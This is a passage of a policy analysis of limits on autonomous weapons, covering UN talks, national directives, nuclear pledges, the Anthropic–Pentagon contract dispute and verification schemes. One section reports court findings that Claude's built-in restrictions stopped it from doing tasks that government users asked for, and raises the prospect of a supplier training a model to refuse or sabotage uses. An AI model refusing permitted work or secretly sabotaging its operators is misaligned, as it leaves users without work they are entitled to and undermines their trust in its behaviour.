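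In the final session, the United States opposed the ban on unforeseeable effects as redundant and proposed narrower wording for the paragraph on which law applies. The draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", which Human Rights Watch had praised because it also covers human rights law. Israel objected that the phrase could bring in obligations from other bodies of law. In den Bosch's summary of the outcome refers instead to international law applicable in armed conflict. Whether this covers human rights law is still open to dispute, because many governments hold that that law continues to apply during a war.

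China took a middle position. It supported developing rules within the convention and called for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say at the preparatory meeting whether the rules should be binding.

Turkey joined the consensus but attached conditions. It said that the elements create no legal obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not want its acceptance of a paragraph on legal reviews to count as evidence that reviews are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. It also said that the report should not form the basis of a binding instrument or require anyone to share source code or training data.

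Turkey and the ICRC agree that the wording on control adds nothing to existing law, but they disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC told the same session that its own concept of control over effects was not a new rule, because IHL already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. If the ICRC is right, the adopted duty is strict even without the deleted paragraphs. If Turkey's narrower view prevails, deleting them removed much of what the duty would have required.

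### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the parties to the CCW use the Seventh Review Conference to consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and to decide by consensus how the group should continue.

UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the secretary-general set a more ambitious goal in 2023, when he recommended concluding a binding instrument by 2026 against weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count is not quite comparable with the earlier 70, because a state can support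 a binding instrument in principle without being ready to negotiate on the chair's text.

The attempt failed just before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing a *Guardian* report, attributes the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist names both the United States and Russia. The GGE now has until 2028 to draw up an instrument, again "by consensus". The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that the conference left it to the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

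*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome as the minimum the parties could agree on. It is still a small step forward, because the mandate has changed from formulating elements of an instrument to working out the instrument itself. But the government that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also refuse "binding" in 2028 if the recommendation on legal force needs consensus too.

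The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single state cannot block it. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can open treaty negotiations, and willing governments can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Either kind of treaty could restore the ceilings removed in September. But Russia has called work in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty would not bind military powers that declined to join.

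## National rules, state agreements and company contracts

The elements that states adopted in Geneva are not binding, so the limits on armed forces come mostly from their own governments. Some governments have also made political commitments to each other, especially about nuclear weapons. In 2026 a software company's contract terms also became a limit, which led to a court case between the company and the US government.

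### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It does not apply to cyber weapons, unguided munitions or mines. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the UN one.

The central rule requires designers to ensure that a weapon's users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This duty concerns design, so a weapon can satisfy it by allowing a commander to exercise judgement, even if she never does. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

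The directive does not define "appropriate" in either place. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the old one. The Arms Control Association also noted that the new version still did not explain the key phrase.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the phrase requires a person to assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. It does not require a human in the loop or manual control of the weapon.

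A more specific provision requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The commander chooses these limits, so if she intends a six-hour search of 400 square kilometres, the weapon may search that whole area for six hours.

The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, and make sure that they understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions. This is a real requirement for human involvement and addresses the weakness Hawley found in the training of Patriot crews.

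### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

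The directive exempts these weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations, again only against equipment;
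- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The rest of the directive still applies to exempt weapons. A Phalanx that protects a crewed warship from missiles fits the second exemption. The navy would need senior approval for the gun to fire at swimmers autonomously, because the exemption covers only defence against equipment. The American system uses the difference between people and objects to help decide who must approve a weapon, while the ICRC wants it to determine whether an autonomous weapon is legal at all.

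Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends partly on how the army intends to use it, so two physically identical missiles can be classified differently. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if gunners follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the tanks they chose are in view when its sensor switches on. They may choose a particular formation, but a model of tank is too general. If the army intends the missile to attack any tank it comes across, it is an autonomous weapon and needs the review.

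Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive is stronger on this point than the Geneva elements, because delegations deleted the elements' provision on reviewing modified weapons.

### Why the directive sets no fixed ceiling

Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon, its interface and the training work as intended, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

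These are serious questions, but none of them rules out any target, area or length of time. In principle, the officials could approve a drone that searches a city for enemy fighters if they were satisfied that it was lawful and that its users could exercise appropriate judgement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which many people had mistaken for a ban.

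The directive's standard for failures is just as flexible. Designers must "minimize" them, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The mine protocol, by contrast, allows no more than one in a thousand scattered mines to still work after 120 days. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the directive's senior review if there is an urgent military need.

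Michael Horowitz, who wrote about meaningful human control with Scharre in 2015, later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive. CSIS quotes him as calling its approach to autonomy "very responsible". The review requires senior officials to consider a weapon before anyone uses it, and they can reject a dangerous design that the directive's drafters did not foresee. But these officials work for the department that wants the weapon, and they decide what "appropriate" means.

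The 2023 version was still current in April 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described it. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update to that version's definitions. The political pressure is towards faster adoption. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

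The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. It must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain why it made the change. Until 2029 it must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could turn the directive's requirements into law, which would make them harder to drop.

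### China's five features

China has proposed a ceiling, but a very high one. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
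- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If any one of the five features were enough to make a weapon unacceptable, every rifle would be banned, because every rifle has the first. The natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. Few weapons do. The table compares two real types of weapon and an imaginary one against the five features.

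| Feature | Old buried mine | Radar-hunting munition | Munition that keeps learning, with a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes, unless someone uses the button |
| Nobody can stop it | Yes | Depends on the model | No |
| Attacks regardless of target | Yes | No | No |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |

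The mine is not covered because it cannot learn. The learning munition can, but it is also excluded because it attacks only certain targets and has a stop button. The button alone would be enough to exclude it, even if the operator did not know when to press it.

If a weapon must have all five features to be covered, the list bans nothing that was previously legal. One of the features is that the weapon attacks regardless of its target. Such a weapon is indiscriminate, so IHL already bans it, and the other four conditions can only narrow the set of weapons covered.

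China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with IHL and stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A munition that recognises tanks accurately but cannot be recalled would not meet this description, but it would not have all five unacceptable features either. The paper does not settle what should happen to such weapons, many of which armies want.

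### Britain and Germany

Britain used to have a similarly high threshold for autonomy. Its 2017 doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent and direction, which no weapon of the time could do. The government could therefore promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything it was likely to build. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments.

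The defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire before any human could react.

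The example works well for ships, but the policy also applies beyond them. The ministry could still accept the involvement of the operator Article 36 describes, who types in a search area and then leaves, if it thought the context allowed it.

German governments have preferred to reject a category of weapon. The 2018 coalition agreement opposed autonomous weapons that are "der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen", or beyond human control, and called for a worldwide ban on them. The 2021 agreement opposed lethal autonomous weapons that are "vollständig" (completely) beyond human control. The added word narrows the category, because hardly any weapon is completely beyond human control if someone chose its target type and search area. The German armed forces are testing loitering munitions whose operators confirm the steps of an attack. These munitions are well outside the category, even if the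 radio link fails at the end of the attack.

Both the German and British policies rule out a machine that chooses its own war aims, but neither sets a time limit on a munition's search for targets or lists the facts an officer must know before launching it.

### Nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement on human involvement is about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them.

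This rule is easier to write than the others because it covers a single decision. Forbidding a machine to decide on a nuclear launch means requiring a person to decide, so the limit on autonomy is also the requirement for human involvement. The rule doesn't need to define a target profile or a search area. Governments also have little reason to want the freedom they are giving up, since a leader who can launch nuclear weapons is unlikely to want software that can launch them on its own.

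But the Lima wording covers only the decision itself. Suppose warning software reports forty incoming missiles, other software recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. A human would still have made the decision, as the wording requires, even if both programs were wrong.

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year.

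A rule that requires a human only for the final decision to launch would have allowed a machine to replace Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov judged correctly that it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to inform those who did.

Governments have been less consistent about the broader promise. The United States included it in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other states endorsed that November. The promise reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which about sixty countries supported but China did not.

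Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Two earlier bills that Congress did not pass, S. 1394 and H.R. 2894, would have forbidden the Department of Defense to spend money on using autonomous weapons to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. A spending ban is stronger than a statement of policy because officials who ignored it would break the law, but a later Congress could repeal either.

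Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be far broader than the Lima commitment, since it would cover every drone strike as well as nuclear launches. But no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" but did not include the promise about military decisions that Bessent described. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak standard, since an analyst who spends 72 seconds on each machine-made target would meet it.

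### Anthropic's two restrictions

In July 2025 the US defence department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

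Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its ordinary one. For example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

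The clause on autonomous warfare is an autonomy ceiling because it bars the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in lethal operations that a machine carries out alone. The company's reason was practical and perhaps temporary. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. This argument supports a moratorium rather than the kind of permanent ban the ICRC wants.

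The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude in any autonomous weapon. The department was reportedly using Claude in the Maven system, which ranked targets in the war against Iran. People approved the strikes, so a clause about autonomous warfare would not have applied to them, however quickly the approvals came. A requirement that staff verify each recommendation would have affected far more of the military's use of Claude.

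The clause was also hard to enforce. The district court found that it was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

### The break with the Pentagon

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, as the court later remarked, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

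Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The government argues that it, not a company, should set the terms of war, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this case most clearly, arguing that a company may refuse to sell to the military but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei accepted in his public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had offered to help it move to another supplier.

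The veto argument is strong against a company that tries to approve operations one by one. It is weaker against a restriction that the customer knew about from the start, because a supplier that sells a truck with a load limit is not vetoing the buyer's deliveries. The department had already used Claude under these terms for months and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

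OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within a day or so of Trump's order. It described much the same limits as Anthropic, including that its technology would not be used to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and prohibits using it to independently direct autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

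So the clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The most relevant department policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement rather than direct control. If senior officials approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, it is hard to see what the clause would forbid. Anthropic's wording would have prohibited a lethal weapon of that kind even with every approval.

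OpenAI argued that its contract refers to the directive as it stood in January 2023, so that version's protections would still apply if the Pentagon later loosened its policy. This could be useful, but the 2023 version sets no fixed limit on autonomy.

OpenAI relied more on engineering. It said the model would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety software and cleared staff involved, and that this would prevent its use in fully autonomous weapons because those need the model on the device. Cloud-only deployment is a meaningful limit for a munition that must keep working when the enemy jams its link, but it would do less to stop a model in a data centre from assigning targets to drones that are still connected.

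### Where the dispute stands

Courts have reached opposite results on Anthropic's two designations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

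A model may refuse a task because of its training, but a contract clause about autonomous warfare cannot disable the model. Lin's ruling attributes one much-cited set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. The Pentagon's better argument is that a supplier opposed to a use might train a later version to refuse it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but the appeals court left the president and the defence secretary to weigh such risks.

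On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation under the second law still stands and keeps Claude out of the department's systems. Even if Anthropic won on every point, the department could still buy from a company that accepts "all lawful uses", because Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers.

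## How each limit is checked and enforced

Autonomy ceilings are easier to verify than requirements for human involvement when they concern certain physical features, such as whether a drone can carry a bomb at all, because an inspector can examine a machine but not a commander's thoughts. This advantage is much smaller for software, which usually determines whether a weapon needs a person to attack. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and a state that signs a treaty will usually know even less about the software in a rival's weapons.

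In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the campaign group ICRAC, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, X-ray-invisible fragments and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. They think a ban on autonomous weapons needs more support, because cheating would be easy and could bring a real military advantage.

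### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. This review should run from the first studies of the weapon until the armed forces adopt it.

A review is a good time to catch a breach of a ceiling on what a weapon is able to do. Under the ban that the ICRC (2026) proposes on autonomous weapons that target people, a stored profile of a human figure would be strong evidence. But nobody has used the weapon in an attack yet, so no commander can have failed to exercise judgement. The most that reviewers can find is that the design or the training would make adequate judgement impossible. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) suggests questions for them, including:

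- which other objects or people fit the target profile;
- whether the area and time are limited enough for a commander to judge the strikes that may follow;
- what the weapon reports back after activation;
- whether the commander can switch it off or change its instructions.

The answers affect each other, since a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller search area. The group does not specify how much control is sufficient, so two honest reviewers could disagree about the same munition.

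In 2017 some governments thought national reviews under existing law would be enough to prevent legal problems with autonomy, while others wanted a specific international duty of human control. The campaign group Article 36 argued for both reviews and a specific duty. Reviewers compare a weapon with existing rules, so they have no specific reason to ask about human control if no rule clearly requires it. The Netherlands thought meaningful human control already followed from existing law and practice and did not need its own rule. Article 36 replied that autonomy was eroding the established legal terms, so states should make the principle explicit.

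A duty of control would give reviewers a definite requirement to check, but only in states that conduct weapons reviews. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but specialists have usually put the number of states known to have a review procedure at about twenty or fewer. The real number may be higher, because states do not have to publish their reviews or report that they conduct them. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have changed little, because it said only that states "should" conduct reviews and encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

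The draft also introduced its list of checks with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) recommends deleting those words, because reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. National reviews cannot replace an international duty, because the officials who conduct them work for the government that wants the weapon, and other governments rarely see the result.

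### Testing

Test results are the main evidence that a weapon stays within a limit on unpredictability. Suppose a treaty allowed an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong object in no more than one in 1,000 engagements. To be 95% confident that a weapon met this standard, an army would need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Strictly, the army would have to repeat the trials after any software update that affected how the weapon recognises targets.

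The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble war. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictable conditions of real combat. The December draft recommended "realistic simulations", but the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged caution about relying on them. Even thousands of simulated attacks will not include a white minibus with a ladder on its roof if the programmers never thought of one.

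The same tests can serve as evidence of human involvement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a weapon, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how the weapon performs. US policy relies heavily on indirect control, through software checks and realistic trials. A good test report gives a commander grounds for trusting the weapon, but it does not show that she read the report or that her mission resembled the trials.

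Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, would rely even more on predictability. She adopts the lawyer Alan Schuller's standard, under which a learning weapon needs no further human control during its deployment if its compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. She also says engineers should, where possible, program such weapons to minimise civilian harm. In her view, requiring a person to approve every attack could mean giving up a future way to save civilians.

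This is a serious argument against compulsory approval if the prediction is sound. But, as Hua partly recognises, the prediction is least reliable for the weapons she has in mind, because some would keep learning after the trials.

### Software that changes after the inspection

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) says that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be the easiest limit to verify. Gun mounts, bomb bays and weapon mounts on wings are visible from outside, so inspectors could look for them at bases and during exercises. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

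A narrower ban that still allowed remote-controlled drones would lose most of this advantage. The same drone can attack under an operator's control or by itself, and the only difference may be the software. Armies would consider an inspection of their code far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. Altmann therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. A US government commission on AI similarly described arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for ways to verify it.

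Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state would find it hard to hide powerful autonomous weapons because they need extensive development and testing. This is less reassuring if the state may legally own the same drones under remote control. It could run many of the trials in simulation, or use an operator who has a veto but never uses it, and a foreign observer would see nothing unusual.

Limits on a weapon's physical features, such as the cluster munitions convention's limits on submunitions, are easier to check than a commander's knowledge. Software limits, including a ban on attacking people, lack this advantage if an army can load a new target profile in minutes.

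Officials who license arms exports may learn more than foreign inspectors, because the seller has to describe the product. If a manufacturer advertises a fully autonomous mode, as the Mini Harpy's has, that would be evidence that the weapon exceeds a capability limit. But a company could deliver a drone without the mode and add it later through an update, so a licence would have to cover software as well as hardware. The exporting state could also ask how the buyer trains its operators, but a breach of a human-involvement requirement would usually happen after delivery, when the exporter is unlikely to see it.

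### Locks and stop buttons

While a weapon is in use, a programmed boundary or timer can prevent some breaches, but neither is fully reliable. If an enemy feeds the weapon false position signals, it may attack outside the boundary while its log records that it stayed inside.

A fixed number in the treaty matters more for outside verification than the lock itself, because outsiders can identify a breach only if they know the limit. If a treaty allowed one hour of searching, radar tracks of a munition circling for two hours would show a breach. If it let each commander set the limit, as the December draft did, outsiders would also need the army's mission file to tell whether the same flight was a breach.

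Engineers can test whether a weapon's stop command works, which would settle whether the weapon meets a rule requiring a way to deactivate it. To find out whether anyone was in a position to use the command, investigators would need to know who was at the console, how many munitions that person was supervising and what the screen showed.

A strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target. Altmann mentions two signs that might still justify suspecting a program: a reaction too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. In a hypothetical case, if 40 drones hit 40 separate vehicles within ten seconds, and a person needs at least five seconds to examine each vehicle, the army would have needed at least 20 operators working without a pause.

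These signs would be evidence against an army under either a ban on machines choosing targets or a requirement that a person approve each target, so they don't make one kind of limit easier to check than the other. They are also inconclusive, because people may have chosen all 40 vehicles an hour earlier.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspectors cannot rule out autonomous attacks in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards that a person controlled each attack. They would require a person to select every target and decide to attack it, with narrow exceptions for defences against things like incoming missiles. The system would work roughly as follows:

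1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device computes a "hash" of this record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The device stores the hash with the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open to inspection.
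4. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
5. The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and check the boxes.
6. If the organisation later asks about an attack, the state hands over the record and the inspectors compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

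In his 2024 version, Altmann suggests that the organisation could choose attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious. It would wait some months before asking about them, though probably not much more than a year. A munition that destroys itself on impact would send its data to the control station before the attack.

A matching record would show that someone or something had issued a command at the console before the weapon fired, and that the console and the weapon were in contact. Gubrud and Altmann admit it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. The record also cannot show what that person was thinking.

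A sealed record could, however, show what was on the operator's screen and for how long. The US delegation told the Geneva group, in a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little if any judgement. A hundred sealed records with two seconds between each recommendation and its approval would be good evidence that an operator was doing this. The scheme is therefore at least as useful for enforcing a human-involvement requirement as for enforcing a ban on autonomous attacks.

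The most serious technical objection is that records can be forged. A hash protects a record against later changes, but it doesn't stop an army from recording false information in the first place. An army could let software choose the target, generate a command a fraction of a second before firing, and film a soldier pressing a key. Both glass boxes would show the right times in the right order. An army could also use unregistered drones without glass boxes. Inspections and personal keys for operators would make such schemes harder to organise, but Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

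An honest army could also fail the check. If the enemy jams the link just after the operator orders an attack, the hash may never reach the weapon. The console would still hold a record of the order, but the inspectors would have no proof that the console and the weapon had been in contact.

Armies may also object that the records would reveal secrets. Gubrud and Altmann reply that anyone who stole the collected hashes would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes themselves, but each is stored with a time, so a thief could learn how many attacks each console had ordered and when. Encrypting the times would probably solve this. The full records are more sensitive because they show how good the sensors are and how the army fights. A year's delay would do little to protect that information in a war that lasts four years.

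Altmann considers political will the main problem. Cost should not be a major obstacle, as he notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and would mainly need to add the hashing and the glass boxes. The scheme would also not require states to hand over their weapons' source code, a step Turkey ruled out in September.

### Investigations

After a suspicious strike, investigators checking whether the weapon exceeded a limit on autonomy would want the wreckage, the software version, the target profile and the log of where and how long the weapon searched. To check whether a human was involved as required, they would need the images and messages that reached the commander, her training record and the time she had to decide. From sensors in the wreckage, they may be able to tell that the weapon could have found its target alone, but not necessarily that it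 did.

The army that carries out an attack normally holds most of the evidence about it. The GGE on LAWS draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, but it would not create an outside body. Months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still had not published its findings, and an internal mechanism like this would not have forced it to. Gubrud and Altmann want an international organisation with the power to investigate, alongside an independent monitor like the one campaign groups run for mines and cluster munitions, which has become widely respected without any official power to inspect.

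Even investigators with full access may struggle to find the cause of a mistake. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, explain that an error in one component can cause errors in others, sometimes indirectly. They propose that developers keep a database for each system, listing every autonomous capability, its known risks, and what the people responsible should watch for at each stage from design to deployment.

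The idea comes from aviation, where investigators examine an aircraft's whole life, not just the pilot's last decisions. In a case like the Patriot shootdowns, such a database could show whether engineers had reported a fault and whether trainers had passed the warning on. Conn and colleagues expect most of these databases to stay confidential, so they would be more useful to a government trying to learn from a mistake than to an outsider who suspects a cover-up.

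### Proving intent

Suppose a screen labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher with 97% confidence, the operator approves the attack, and the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, an honest mistake about the facts can exclude guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Carelessness is normally not enough for a conviction. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, but that would help a prosecutor only if the operator had noticed something was wrong and gone ahead anyway.

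Command responsibility is hard to apply to harm caused by an autonomous weapon. It makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A weapon cannot commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one either. In that case, there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be liable.

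Both kinds of limit could make conduct before an attack an offence. Under a ceiling on autonomy, a court could punish the officials and manufacturers who built or sold a forbidden weapon, and the officers who deployed it. The prosecutor would need to show that they knew what the weapon could do, but not that they wanted civilians to die. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions already require their parties to set penalties for banned activities.

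If the law required human involvement, it could be an offence to launch a weapon without a required check, or to order staff to approve targets faster than they could examine them. A military court could also punish serious negligence as a breach of duty without treating it as a war crime.

Gubrud and Altmann would not let commanders or operators escape responsibility by citing their reliance on the machine or its technical limits. A commander without enough information would have to hold fire, and an operator without proper control would have to refuse to use the system. But their standard also requires the commander to judge the target without relying on machine assessment or on data preprocessed by a machine. Taken literally, this would rule out modern radar, which processes its signals before anyone sees them. A duty to confirm the target from an independent source, where time allows,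 would be more realistic.

Authorising a weapon's actions in writing beforehand could make it easier to prove what a commander knew. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher S. Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before a mission, commanders would work through simulations that slow down fast operations, or speed up slow ones, to a pace people can follow. They would then set out what the weapon may do.

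After an incident, lawyers could compare the attack with the directive. If the simulations had shown the weapon mistaking ambulances for rocket launchers, the commander could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. The directive could also protect a commander who had prepared carefully.

### When the state answers for the weapon

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This argument is most convincing for the responsibility of individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no soldier is guilty of a crime, so a claimant against a state does not have to prove what the operator intended.

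The claimant still has to show which state carried out the attack and which rule it broke. An accidental strike on an ambulance may break no existing rule if the commander took every feasible precaution. A ceiling or a human-involvement requirement would give the claimant a more definite rule. Wreckage alone might prove that a weapon exceeded a physical ceiling, but evidence that nobody checked the target would probably be in the attacking state's files.

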